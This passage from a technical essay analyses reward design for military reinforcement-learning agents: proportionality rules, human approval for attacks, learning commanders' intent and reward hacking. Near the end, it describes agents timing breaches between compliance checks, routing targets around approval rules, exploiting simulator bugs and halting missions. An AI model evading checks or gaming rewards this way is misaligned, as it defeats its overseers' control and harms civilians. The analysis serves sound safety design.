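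These duties suit a reward function better than proportionality does, because they mostly compare one amount of civilian harm with another. Suppose the escort can stop the sniper equally well with rifle fire, a guided missile or artillery, with 0.1, 0.8 and 12 expected civilian deaths respectively. A legal adviser rules the artillery excessive and the other two proportionate. If the reward penalises only excessive attacks, the agent has no reason to prefer the rifles to the missile, although the law requires it to. The designer therefore needs a penalty for all expected civilian harm as well as a ban on excessive attacks. The designer can use that penalty to rank options with a similar military advantage, without having to state what a life is worth in military terms.

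What counts as "feasible" is also a matter of judgment. Algeria interprets the word to mean feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to its declaration in the legal database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency. An escort with a drone overhead can therefore check more than an escort without one, and a fair reward is based on how the agent's choice compares with the options it had.

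If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use, Article 52(3) of the treaty presumes that it is not. A program can apply that presumption easily enough, but the article does not define how much doubt triggers it.

### Fifty-four situations and an expert rule

Two studies from 2026 train agents to make the proportionality judgment itself. In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis describes each attack by four features. Civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage are each low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 54$ situations. The agent sees one at random and answers "proportional" or "disproportional". It gains 10 points if its answer matches an expert rule and loses 10 otherwise. The injury feature covers only physical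 injury in the first version of the task, and the second version adds psychological harm.

Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated return for each answer in each situation. After every answer it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and $s'$ is the next situation. Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* tests two other algorithms on the same features and rewards. SARSA replaces the best next answer in the formula with the one the agent actually gives. PPO adjusts the probability of each answer directly, in small steps.

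| Algorithm | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, psychological harm added | Episodes until rewards levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% | about 100 and 200 |
| SARSA | 44% | 41% | about 100 and 200 |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | about 600 and 800 |

The agents faced the same 54 situations in testing as in training, so a score of 100 percent means that an agent reproduced the whole rule. The score does not show that the rule is good law, or that the agent could judge an attack the table does not describe. Because the rule gives all 54 answers, a programmer could store them without training an agent. Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting and proposes richer data, and both papers leave real-world uncertainty to future work.

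The SARSA scores are below the 50 percent that a coin toss would average, whatever the labels were. They are probably also below what an agent would score by always answering "proportional". In the Q-learning study, the rule labelled 34 of the 54 situations proportional in the first version and 32 in the second, so such an agent would have scored 63 and 59 percent. The SARSA study does not publish its label counts, so this comparison holds only if both studies used the same rule, as their shared design suggests.

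The scores also conflict with SARSA's training record. In the first version, its rewards levelled off at about +48 per episode, close to those of the other two algorithms, but an agent that answered correctly 44 percent of the time would lose an average of 1.2 points per answer. Maathuis attributes the low scores to limited exploration and the bias from updating estimates with other estimates. Neither explains how an agent that was usually wrong could earn a positive total, so a fault in the evaluation seems at least as likely. The scores are therefore not a good enough reason to reject SARSA.

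Adding psychological harm reduced the number of proportional situations by two. Gisel's list of potentially controversial legal questions includes whether mental harm counts at all. Q-learning and PPO learned both versions perfectly, so their accuracy cannot help settle that question.

The equal reward and penalty would matter more if the agent were unsure whether an attack was proportionate. If it gained 10 points for a right decision and lost 10 for a wrong one, it would approve any attack that was more likely than not to be proportionate. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Gisel quotes, favours the civilian population where there is reason to hesitate. If the penalty for wrongly approving an attack were 170 points instead of 10, the agent would approve only when it was more than 90 percent sure.

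Someone also has to assign values to the four features. Deciding that killing a particular sniper on a particular street brings a "medium" advantage is a large part of the judgment, and in both studies someone makes that decision before the agent receives any input.

### The dispute over coding the judgment

Existing military practice lends some support to the view that software can help with proportionality. Technologically advanced militaries estimate civilian harm with statistical tools that account for the munition, the time of day and how crowded the area is. Some also use a matrix that ranks harm and military advantage as low, medium or high, so Maathuis's table resembles a real planning aid. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks for a panel at the international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Conroy (2024) goes further and agrees that autonomous weapons could comply with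 the law better than people do. This would require investment in current data about the civilian environment, legal reviews of weapons, and tests that include legally relevant factors. Conroy worries that too few people are interested in paying for it.

The main objection is that these tools cover only part of the comparison. The experts at the 2016 meeting stressed that an estimate of civilian harm is not a proportionality assessment, and many thought the matrices could support a commander's decision but not replace it. An agent also needs agreed answers to learn from, but some of the experts had put the same hypothetical case to different militaries and received radically different replies. One expert described a strike that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and felt there was no straight answer. If a designer labels that case "proportional",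 the agent will learn to treat one lawyer's opinion as fact.

A defender can reply that people disagree too, and that the law allows for it. Most of the experts accepted that commanders have some latitude within a shared outer limit of what is reasonable. A program would then need to stay inside that limit, not find a single right answer. This is a good reply to the demand for perfect accuracy, but a less convincing case for deploying one policy widely, because a hundred copies of one policy are more likely to repeat the same mistake than a hundred commanders with different views.

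A strict limit on civilian harm avoids most of the argument about proportionality. During its 2011 campaign in Libya, NATO applied a policy of "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury. US guidance issued in 2013 required "near certainty" that a strike in certain areas would not injure or kill noncombatants. Both standards were stricter than the law requires. A program can apply such a limit without assigning a value to the military advantage, because an attack that will almost certainly harm no civilians can hardly be excessive.

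This works only for limits close to zero. Under a limit of five expected deaths, an agent could kill four residents to stop a sniper who posed little danger to an armoured convoy. But a limit near zero may prevent the escort from shooting back at all, if even rifle fire carries an expected 0.1 civilian deaths. Arkin's ethical governor took its acceptable level of harm from a table of hypothetical values, and someone still has to justify any figure well above zero for the attack in question.

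Programmers can therefore code rules for the clear cases at either extreme, but a person needs to judge the cases in between. Armed forces use their matrices of expected harm and military advantage in much this way. They rule out an attack at once if the expected harm is high and the advantage is low, and may refer other combinations to a higher commander.

### Teaching the agent to ask

The designer can let the agent refer the decision to a person, as well as attack or hold fire. Many forces already require something similar. Gisel describes standing orders that set a number of expected civilian casualties above which a higher commander must approve an attack. In recent conflicts this threshold has fallen from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. Some experts objected that referral passes the problem to a higher commander without defining "excessive". Others answered that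 a higher commander has more information, legal advice and distance from the fighting, and is less likely to go ahead just because a team has spent weeks tracking the target.

For cases above the number, a mask can block the attack until approval arrives. Below it, the agent can learn when to ask, and the reward function has to put a price on asking. The trade-off resembles the earlier one over approaching cars, with $L$ now the cost of a disproportionate attack, $C$ the cost of wrongly holding fire and $p$ the probability that the attack is proportionate. If asking costs $c$ points and always produces the right decision, it is the cheapest choice when

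$$\frac{c}{C} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With $L = 50$ and $C = 10$ as before, the price changes the agent's behaviour as follows:

| Price of asking | Holds fire if $p$ is below | Asks | Attacks if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Always, unless already certain | – |
| 0.5 | 5% | From 5% to 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | From 20% to 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | From 50% to 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 83% | Never | 83% |

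The agent stops asking once the penalty for asking reaches $LC/(L+C)$, or about 8.3 points here. The last column deserves a legal adviser's closest attention. At a penalty of 5, the agent will attack on its own authority even with an almost one in ten chance that the attack is disproportionate. The designer can raise the required confidence that an attack is proportionate to 99 percent by cutting the penalty for asking to 0.5 or raising $L$ to 500.

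Much of the penalty for asking the commander a question should come from the delay. Suppose an answer takes ten minutes and the convoy, under fire, loses an average of 0.2 trucks in that time. At 10 points per truck, the wait reduces the expected reward by 2 points. If the simulator models the wait, the reward already includes this loss, and a separate penalty would count it twice. If simulated commanders answer instantly and asking carries no penalty, the agent will learn to ask about nearly everything, and in deployment the convoy will stay under fire while the agent waits for answers.

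In a heavy ambush, a ten-minute delay might mean losing a whole truck. The agent would then lose 10 points by asking, so it never asks and decides alone when it has the least time to look for civilians. The standing orders also make an exception for troops under fire, but Gisel's account of military practice suggests a way to limit the risk. Soldiers in an ambush are trained to aim at the source of the fire. If they call for artillery, an operations centre quickly checks whether the area is populated, whether protected buildings are nearby and what the weapon is likely to do. The escort's mask could likewise allow aimed rifle fire without approval but always require approval for artillery.

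Asking for legal advice also takes up an adviser's time. If 40 vehicles each send three requests an hour and each request takes five minutes to answer, the work would occupy ten advisers. A designer could use constrained training to limit the average number of requests, but the agent would then have a reason to decide some doubtful cases alone to stay within the limit. For attacks near homes, it is safer to provide more advisers or allow fewer attacks than to limit requests.

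Research on learning agents offers some support for asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that faces mistakes it cannot undo. For example, one of two untried actions may lead permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and an agent on its own can learn which is which only by risking disaster. The agent in the study instead asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues count these requests separately from regret, which is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's, so they don't have to set a reward penalty for each request. They prove that both requests and regret can grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so that over time the agent performs almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

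The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. This is doubtful for proportionality, where a single fact can reverse the answer. For example, a school may look the same from the air on a weekday and during the holidays. The guarantee also weakens as more features are used to describe each situation. With four features, as in Maathuis's table, the bound on total regret grows roughly as $T^{0.9}$ over $T$ decisions, so halving the average regret could take about a thousand times as many decisions. The agent also learns only to match its mentor, whose judgment may be poor. Finally, a commander would welcome fewer questions over time in route planning, but may want every attack near an occupied building referred, however experienced the agent is.

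Agents may also find ways around approval requirements. Gisel reports that in coalitions, a force without an approval rule has sometimes carried out a mission in place of one that would have needed permission. A team of agents could likewise learn to pass targets to whichever member can fire without approval. The designer can prevent this by attaching the requirement to the attack rather than to the unit that carries it out.

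Approval also has to expire. Suppose a commander approves a missile strike on the sniper and a family then walks onto the roof. Article 57 requires the attacker to call off the strike if the expected harm has become excessive. If the program stores the approval as a permanent flag, the agent will still treat the strike as permitted. The flag should switch off when civilians appear or the sniper moves, so that the agent has to ask again.

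## Giving the agent the commander's intent

An approval rule makes the agent stop and ask, but for most of the drive to the clinic the convoy will have nobody to ask, or no time. A lieutenant in that position relies on the commander's intent. An agent can do so only if its inputs or training reflect the mission's purpose. The designer can include an objective in the agent's observations, or have a language model turn written instructions into reward code. Other methods infer the reward from people's comparisons, their past conduct, or an earlier, imperfect reward.

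The earlier case of the empty clinic, whose patients are now in a school, is a good test of these methods. An agent that has learned the purpose would continue to the school, while one that has learned only past orders would unload at the clinic.

### The objective as an input

The simplest method adds the objective to what the agent observes. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, where $g$ is the stated objective. During training the program draws objectives at random and scores each mission with the reward function $r_g$ that belongs to the objective it drew:

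$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_g(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

One policy therefore learns several kinds of behaviour, and a user can switch between them without retraining.

In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues tried giving an agent the commander's intent in ReLeGSim, the German battalion-level simulator, before the team turned to masks. The operator picked a priority on screen and the agent received it as text. Each priority had its own reward, and if several applied at once, the program added up their weighted rewards. The agent's orders used a vocabulary of only 22 words and symbols, including "attack", "artillery" and the ten digits, because training was very slow in early trials with a larger vocabulary. Training began with one fixed objective and some extra rewards to help the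 agent learn, and later mixed several objectives at random. A run of a billion simulation steps took seven days on a server with two graphics cards.

The same policy moved its companies differently under different priorities. Under one, it attacked as fast as possible while still trying to win. Under another, it tried to lose as few units as possible, which Möbius and colleagues say is usually the better strategy. An agent trained on three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained on a single priority, but later overtook it. The researchers attribute this to wider exploration. The operator can also change the objective mid-mission, for instance from moving under cover to destroying the enemy once contact occurs.

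The evidence consists mainly of maps of two missions and a training curve. The paper does not report how often the agent followed its priority, or how many units the cautious setting saved. It mentions that later agents should uphold rules of engagement, but it measured behaviour under objectives, not compliance with any rule. The same team later judged reward shaping inadequate for making agents follow a plan. Möbius and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with demonstrating this, although that paper did not test it.

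The method is limited because it treats the commander's words as labels. "Attack as quickly as possible" has an effect because a programmer wrote a reward for speed and paired it with that phrase. If a commander typed "keep the townspeople willing to let us through", the agent's response would be close to arbitrary, because nobody had paired a reward with those words. The method lets a commander choose among orders that somebody foresaw, which is useful when priorities shift during a mission, but it doesn't let the commander convey a purpose.

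### Commands that win and commands that do nothing

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, a study by Dutch aerospace and defence researchers, describes a game-playing agent that takes four commands at a time. The commands cover its economy, the types of unit it builds, its military posture and the use of its workers, and there are 192 possible combinations. A second learning program, the strategist, chooses the combination based on what it has seen of the opponent.

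The posture commands roughly met their success targets without changing how the agent moved its army, partly because some of them matched what it already did. The researchers give two more reasons why the problem didn't show in the success rates. First, the program issues the attack command only once an army exists, when the success criterion is often easy to meet. Second, a command without effect wins no extra games, so the strategist seldom picks it, and training produces few results that could reveal the problem. The researchers recommend measuring adherence by giving two different commands in the same situation and comparing what follows.

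The command-following agent won more often than an ordinary agent with the same network, training budget and opponents against three of the twelve opponents they were tested on. Against a strong opponent that neither agent had trained against, it won 97 percent of its games, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary agent. It won 34 percent against the strongest opponent, compared with 1 percent, and 93 percent against a third, compared with 61 percent. There was no significant difference against the other nine. These results come from one training run per agent and one map. Fixed commands chosen for each opponent did as well as the strategist, so the improvement seems to come from training with commands rather than from choosing them cleverly during play.

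Against an opponent called coacAI, the agent won all eight test games when commanded to build light units, but lost all eight from the same positions when commanded to build heavy units. It carried out the second order exactly, even though doing so meant losing. A subordinate who knew that the commander's intent was to win would have questioned the order, but the agent had no way to do so.

### Letting a language model write the reward

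If every objective needs its own reward function, a language model can at least do the writing. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, split the reward between two levels of decision. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, such as fetching a box, and a low-level policy carries it out. With $o$ for the current subtask and $o^-$ for the previous one, the rewards are

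$$r_H(o^-, s, o) = r_{\text{task}}(s, o) + \tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$$

$$r_L(s, o, a) = r_{\text{sub}}(s, o, a) + \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

The first term in each line is the existing reward for completing the mission or the subtask. The language model writes the terms with a tilde from a plain-English instruction. Splitting the reward matters for an order such as "deliver all the food before any of the medicine", which depends on what the agent delivered last. If the state doesn't include the last delivery, a single reward that depends only on the state and action cannot express the order. "Warn first" had the same problem. Here the previous subtask provides the missing information, though the record goes back only one subtask.

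The prompt contains a description of the task, the rough size of its rewards, parts of the simulator's code, lists of subtasks and actions, and the instruction. In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote eight candidates in each of three trials. The program discarded code that would not run or referred to variables the agent could not use, trained agents on the rest, and kept those that still finished the task. No one scored adherence to the instruction until the final evaluation.

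One of the test tasks, Rescue World, resembles the relief mission. The agent collects and delivers supplies, and the instruction is to finish one type before starting another and to avoid hazardous zones while carrying a load. In the other tasks an agent moves apples and eggs to a sink or prepares a salad in a preferred order. Qian and colleagues compared their method with a single reward written by the same language model, and with agents that received no instruction. The table gives the share of policies that reached the highest possible score for the task and the instruction together:

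| Task | No instruction | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue supplies | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Salad | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people recruited online, half for the rescue task and half for the salad task, also watched videos and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, on a scale of 1 to 5. In Rescue World, the two-level agents scored 4.64 overall and the single-reward agents 3.46.

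The two-level method is clearly better, but the percentages in the table overstate how well both methods work because they exclude candidates that failed the task. The Rescue World figures are consistent with nine fully obedient policies out of thirteen. That would mean only about 38 percent of all 24 candidate rewards produced an agent that completed the task and followed the whole instruction, and a designer would still have to identify them.

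Some of the failures would be hard to spot in the code. One instruction was to keep away from a stool while on the way to pick up or deliver an egg. The single rewards applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down the egg, so it walked past the stool freely. On average, these agents were worse at avoiding the stool than agents given no instruction. A reward meant to keep the convoy away from a school could contain the same mistake and penalise the trucks only if they stopped there. A legal adviser who saw "school" next to a large negative number might well approve it.

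*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) adds automatic reward revision for teams of robots. A language model breaks a task into stages and writes a reward for each. A second model, which can process images, judges whether the trained robots succeeded and suggests changes if they did not. In one case, two robot arms failed to lift a pot high enough. The revised reward raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, cut the weight on keeping the pot level from 2 to 1, and changed the lifting formula. The arms then succeeded.

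The ratio between the two weights rose fivefold. That is ordinary tuning for a pot, but if the terms had been on-time delivery and lost trucks, the program would have changed the commander's priorities without approval. The designer should let the program adjust only the terms that speed up learning and lock the ones that express what the commander values.

The judging model assessed 30 of 35 final attempts correctly. It accepted none of the 23 failures but rejected 5 of the 12 successes, a cautious kind of error that only leads to extra training. With so few failures, the true rate of wrongly accepting one could still be as high as about 12 percent. Results also varied between trials, and the main success rates Choi and colleagues report are for the best three of five.

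If the prompt includes the commander's intent, a language model can use general knowledge about medicine and patients, which labels lack, to write a reward for getting supplies to patients rather than to a building. But it has to write the reward before the mission, using the variables the simulator provides. If the simulator does not track where the patients are, the model cannot reward finding them. The code is also fixed once training starts, like any other reward function.

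### Learning from comparisons

A commander who could not write a reward function can usually say which of two missions went better. In preference learning, officers compare pairs of recorded missions, and a program fits a reward function that accounts for their choices. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the fitted function gives mission A a total of $R_A$ and mission B a total of $R_B$, then

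$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose officers prefer A in 80 percent of comparisons. Solving for the difference gives

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

An even split implies a reward difference of zero, and a 99 percent preference implies about 4.6. The program adjusts the reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible, and the agent then trains on that function. The method can teach behaviour that is hard to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons of short clips.

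The precision of the estimated difference of 1.39 depends on the sample size. With 20 comparisons, its standard error is about 0.56, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3 and 2.5. A hundred comparisons would reduce the standard error to 0.25.

A second problem is that the formula measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care, and more comparisons do not fix this. Suppose two missions differ only in that one loses a truck, and officers tired from a long session pick the better one 80 percent of the time. The truck is then worth 1.39 points. Suppose two others differ only in that one arrives a minute earlier, with the times displayed in large type, and 99 percent pick the earlier one. The minute is then worth 4.6 points, more than three trucks. The remedy is to ask officers to choose between missions that trade one loss against the other, such as a lost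 truck against an hour's delay, so that their answers show how much delay a truck is worth.

Officers' comparisons can capture part of the commander's purpose. If officers saw one convoy unload at the empty clinic and another go on to the school, where the patients are, they would prefer the second without having to explain why. A reward fitted to these comparisons could reflect that preference if its inputs include the patients' location. But someone has to think of the situation first, or the agent has to encounter it by chance during training.

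Comparisons cannot convey an absolute ban, because they produce a finite penalty unless the preference is unanimous. The ban on the hospital zone therefore still belongs in the action mask.

### Learning from what commanders did

Armed forces hold far more records of past missions than comparisons between missions. One of the two ways to learn from these records is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to copy the recorded action in each situation. Möbius and colleagues use a version in which rule-based agents demonstrate established tactics, mainly to speed up early training. A cloned agent picks up habits without learning the reasons for them, so if every recorded convoy unloaded at the clinic, the agent will unload there too.

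Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make the expert's observed conduct a good choice. Möbius and colleagues (2023) mention it as an option when a reward is hard to define and expert data exist, but they did not try it.

Suppose that on ten missions a commander took a bypass that added 30 minutes instead of driving through a crowded market. If the commander chose sensibly, avoiding the market is worth at least 30 minutes, but the records do not show whether it is worth 31 minutes or a whole day. If on an eleventh mission the bypass would have added two hours and the commander drove through the market, the value lies between 30 minutes and two hours. The agent therefore learns little about priorities from routine missions, and the designer needs records of close decisions. A lawful commander never enters the hospital zone, so the records fit a moderate dislike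 of the zone as well as they fit an absolute ban.

Some ambiguity about the expert's reward remains, no matter how many records there are. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything an expert does. Practical methods rule out such rewards by adding assumptions, for example that experts choose better options more often, following a formula like Bradley-Terry's.

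Past conduct also reflects past circumstances. Commanders may have avoided a bridge because their trucks were too heavy for it, or held fire because the rules of engagement were stricter that year. An agent that attributes these choices to the commander's values will keep avoiding the bridge even when its trucks are lighter. The method will also treat mistakes as intended unless somebody marks them as errors. If the records include the Ranger platoon that fired on the wrong location, it will infer that the platoon leader wanted to fire there.

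Even so, inverse reinforcement learning can come closer than behavioral cloning to inferring the purpose behind recorded behavior. If some recorded convoys arrived to find the staff gone and went looking for them, a reward for getting supplies to patients explains the record better than a reward for reaching the building. Without such cases, both rewards explain it equally well.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

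Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a different use of the reward function in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the scenarios the designer had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w$ the weights that express the true aims, and $M$ the training scenarios. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, M)\, P(w)$$

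The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce behaviour that serves their true aims in the training scenarios. The reward value they assign to something is therefore strong evidence of those aims if that thing appeared in the scenarios, and almost no evidence if it did not.

Suppose the training maps contain muddy tracks but no camps for displaced people. The written reward deducts 1 point per minute and nothing for driving through mud or a camp, and the direct route through either saves 20 minutes. The agent initially assigns equal probability to a true penalty of 0 or 50 points for driving through mud, and does the same for a camp.

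In training, the convoy drives through the mud, and a designer who minded that would probably have changed the reward. To estimate how probable this is, suppose the designer chooses between a reward that sends the convoy through the mud and one that sends it around, with the odds given by the Bradley-Terry formula after dividing all points by 10. The designer has an 88 percent chance of choosing the first reward if mud is harmless and a 5 percent chance if it does 50 points of harm. The agent's confidence that mud is harmless therefore rises from 50 to 95 percent. No camp appeared in training, so the zero written for camps is no evidence that they are harmless, and the agent's odds on that stay even.

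On a new map, the convoy drives through mud because the expected penalty is about 2.5 points, much less than the 20-point penalty for a detour. It goes around a camp because driving through one has an expected penalty of 25 points. An agent that optimized the reward as written would have driven through both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grid maps. The designer's reward covered grass and dirt but not lava, which the agent then encountered. Agents that followed the reward literally often crossed the lava, while those using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The latter planned more cautiously than the convoy in the example, choosing the route that did best under the worst plausible reward. Under that rule, with both penalties still possible, the convoy would avoid the mud too, because of the remaining 5 percent. In a town with enough unfamiliar features, such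 an agent may conclude that every route is too risky and stay at base, so the designer has to decide how much caution the mission can tolerate.

This method comes closest to the way a lieutenant reads an order. The clinic had staff in it in every training scenario, so a reward for reaching the clinic would have produced the same behaviour as a reward for handing supplies to the staff. The agent should therefore consider that either could be the intended reward. When the clinic is empty, the two rewards favour different behaviour, which gives the agent a reason to keep looking for the staff or to ask headquarters.

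It can do this only if the designer has listed "supplies reach the staff" among the things the commander might value. The agent also needs a lot of computation to work out how other possible rewards would have turned out in training. That is practical on a small grid, but hardly in a combat simulator where a single training run takes days. If the designer never looked at how the agent behaved in training, the written reward is much weaker evidence than the method assumes.

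### Whose intent the agent learns

A reward inferred from people depends on which people the designer asks. CSIAC's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts*, an article from a US defence information centre, points out that two experienced leaders may make different tactical decisions in the same situation. The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish such disagreement from hesitation. An 80 percent preference for A could come from officers who all lean towards A but sometimes choose B, or from eight officers who always choose A and two who always choose B. The fitted difference is 1.39 in both cases, although in the second it does not match any officer's view.

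Pooling can even erase clear opinions. Suppose three commanders rank the direct road, the bypass and waiting for the engineers:

| Commander | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct road | Bypass | Wait |
| B | Bypass | Wait | Direct road |
| C | Wait | Direct road | Bypass |

Two of the three commanders prefer the direct road to the bypass, two prefer the bypass to waiting, and two prefer waiting to the direct road. The reward function that best fits these preferences gives all three plans the same reward, so the agent learns to be indifferent between them even though every commander has a firm ranking.

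Before settling a disagreement, the designer should check whether it changes the plan. In the earlier table of convoy plans, the bypass scored best at any penalty between 0.4 and 48 points per truck. Two commanders who value a truck at 5 and 45 points would therefore both choose the bypass, despite the ninefold difference. If the second commander valued a truck at 60 points, that commander would want the convoy to turn back at the first sign of trouble, and someone with authority over both would have to decide.

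DARPA's In the Moment programme has studied disagreement among experts. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people hard scenarios, record the range of their decisions and see where an algorithm's choices fell within that range, instead of scoring the algorithm against a single right answer. The main domain is medical triage, and the systems researchers have reported on are language models steered towards a person's attributes, not reinforcement-learning agents.

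The clearest results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. The study measured how 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, weighed four things: a patient's responsibility for the situation, a patient's ties to the participant's unit, the participant's own safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. Participants then saw decisions by AI systems that matched their own tendencies to varying degrees, and rated how much they trusted each system.

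Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in the ratings. The effect on delegation looked larger. When participants had to choose, they picked a system aligned to a target profile over an unaligned one 85 percent of the time. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a contractor on the programme, also reports higher trust in aligned systems, and says that a second phase, begun in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity.

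These findings show that people prefer to delegate to a system that decides as they would, not that its decisions are better. Some of the attributes should also worry a legal adviser. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset of triage choices that often have no right answer, with each option labeled by the attribute it expresses. *ALIGN* (2025) uses that dataset to compare two settings of a language model that must choose between treating a thief and treating the person who tried to stop the theft. The unaligned model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. The model treats the other person first when it is set to value moral desert.

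In war that setting could be unlawful. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, which rules out giving priority to the more deserving patient or to one's own unit. An agent that learned a medic's preference for comrades would learn to break the law. The designer can therefore use preferences, however they are collected, only for choices that the law and the rules of engagement leave open.

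Within those limits, learning one commander's priorities suits a military better than pooling everyone's, because the intent belongs to the officer in charge of the mission. But officers hand over command, sometimes in the middle of an operation. If the designer supplies the commander's priorities as an input and trains the agent on a wide range of them, a new commander can replace the old priorities without retraining the agent. The Dutch game study gives a reason to check the handover by running the agent from the same position with both sets of priorities to see whether it acts differently.

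## How agents exploit the gap between reward and intent

Even an agent that adjusts correctly to a new commander's priorities can exploit a gap between its reward and the commander's purpose. These gaps have several causes, and each needs a different fix.

### Five causes on the road to the clinic

The simplest cause of the gap is a term missing from the reward. If the reward covers only delivery, time and lost trucks, an agent directing a convoy will send it across a farmer's wheat to save ten minutes, because the reward doesn't account for crop damage or whether the farmer will let the next convoy through. The designer can add a term for crops, but must also anticipate other things the convoy could damage, such as wells and graves.

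A published military reward leaves out part of the commander's intent. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes an "artificial commander" that the US Army Research Laboratory trained on a scenario called Tiger Claw. A task force has to cross a wadi, destroy the enemy and seize an objective named Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass to the east. In the version built in StarCraft II, the agent earned 10 points when a unit crossed the wadi and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed. It earned nothing for seizing Lion. After 8,000 simulated battles, the agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, but its higher score doesn't mean it carried out the order better. The laboratory planned to add rewards based on the commander's intent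 later.

A second cause is a measure the agent can raise without doing what the measure stands for. Suppose the commander wants a fast convoy and the designer rewards the average speed of its six trucks. Five can do 50 kilometres an hour, but the sixth, carrying refrigerated medicines, can do only 20. If all six drive together, the average is 20. If the slow truck stays at base and the others drive at full speed, the average is $5 \times 50 / 6 \approx 42$, but the medicines never arrive.

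The Tiger Claw reward may have had a similar weakness. The main text mentions a 10-point deduction for retreating across the wadi, but the table of rewards and the account of the experiment omit it. If the program rewarded every crossing without this deduction, a unit could gain points by shuttling back and forth, like the convoy in the earlier shaping example.

A third cause is that the scorer can miss breaches. The earlier penalty calculation used a fixed detection rate for entries into the hospital zone, but training can lower that rate. Suppose the program checks positions every five minutes and the drive through the zone takes four. A convoy that enters at a random moment has an 80 percent chance of being inside during a check. But if the agent can observe the clock, which it needs to arrive by dusk, it can learn to enter just after one check and leave before the next. The detection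 rate then falls to zero, and the designer sees a record of perfect compliance. Random check times would stop the agent from timing its entry, and checking at every step would leave no interval to exploit.

Faults in the simulator are a fourth cause. Scenario writers may program an ambush to start when the lead truck enters a marked region of the map. An agent can then learn to avoid the ambush by taking the convoy off the road for fifty metres to go around the region, a detour that would be useless against real gunmen. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe a real case from the Atari game Riverraid. They rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation runs on.

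Finally, the agent may refuse to act. Heavy penalties can keep the convoy at base, but the agent may also stop partway. Suppose delivery earns 100 points before dusk and nothing afterwards, and the convoy is still five kilometres from the clinic at sunset. Driving on can no longer earn points, and each truck lost would subtract 10, so the best policy under this reward is to park, even though the clinic still needs the bandages.

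Before changing the reward, the designer should check whether it caused the agent's odd behaviour by using it to score a scripted convoy that carries out the mission properly. If the script scores less than the agent, the reward is at fault. If the script scores more, the agent has failed to learn, as probably happened with the idle marines in the Army's StarCraft battles, and adding another reward term may only hide the problem.

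### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Designers might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one can exist. They compare the expected return of policies under the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

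$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

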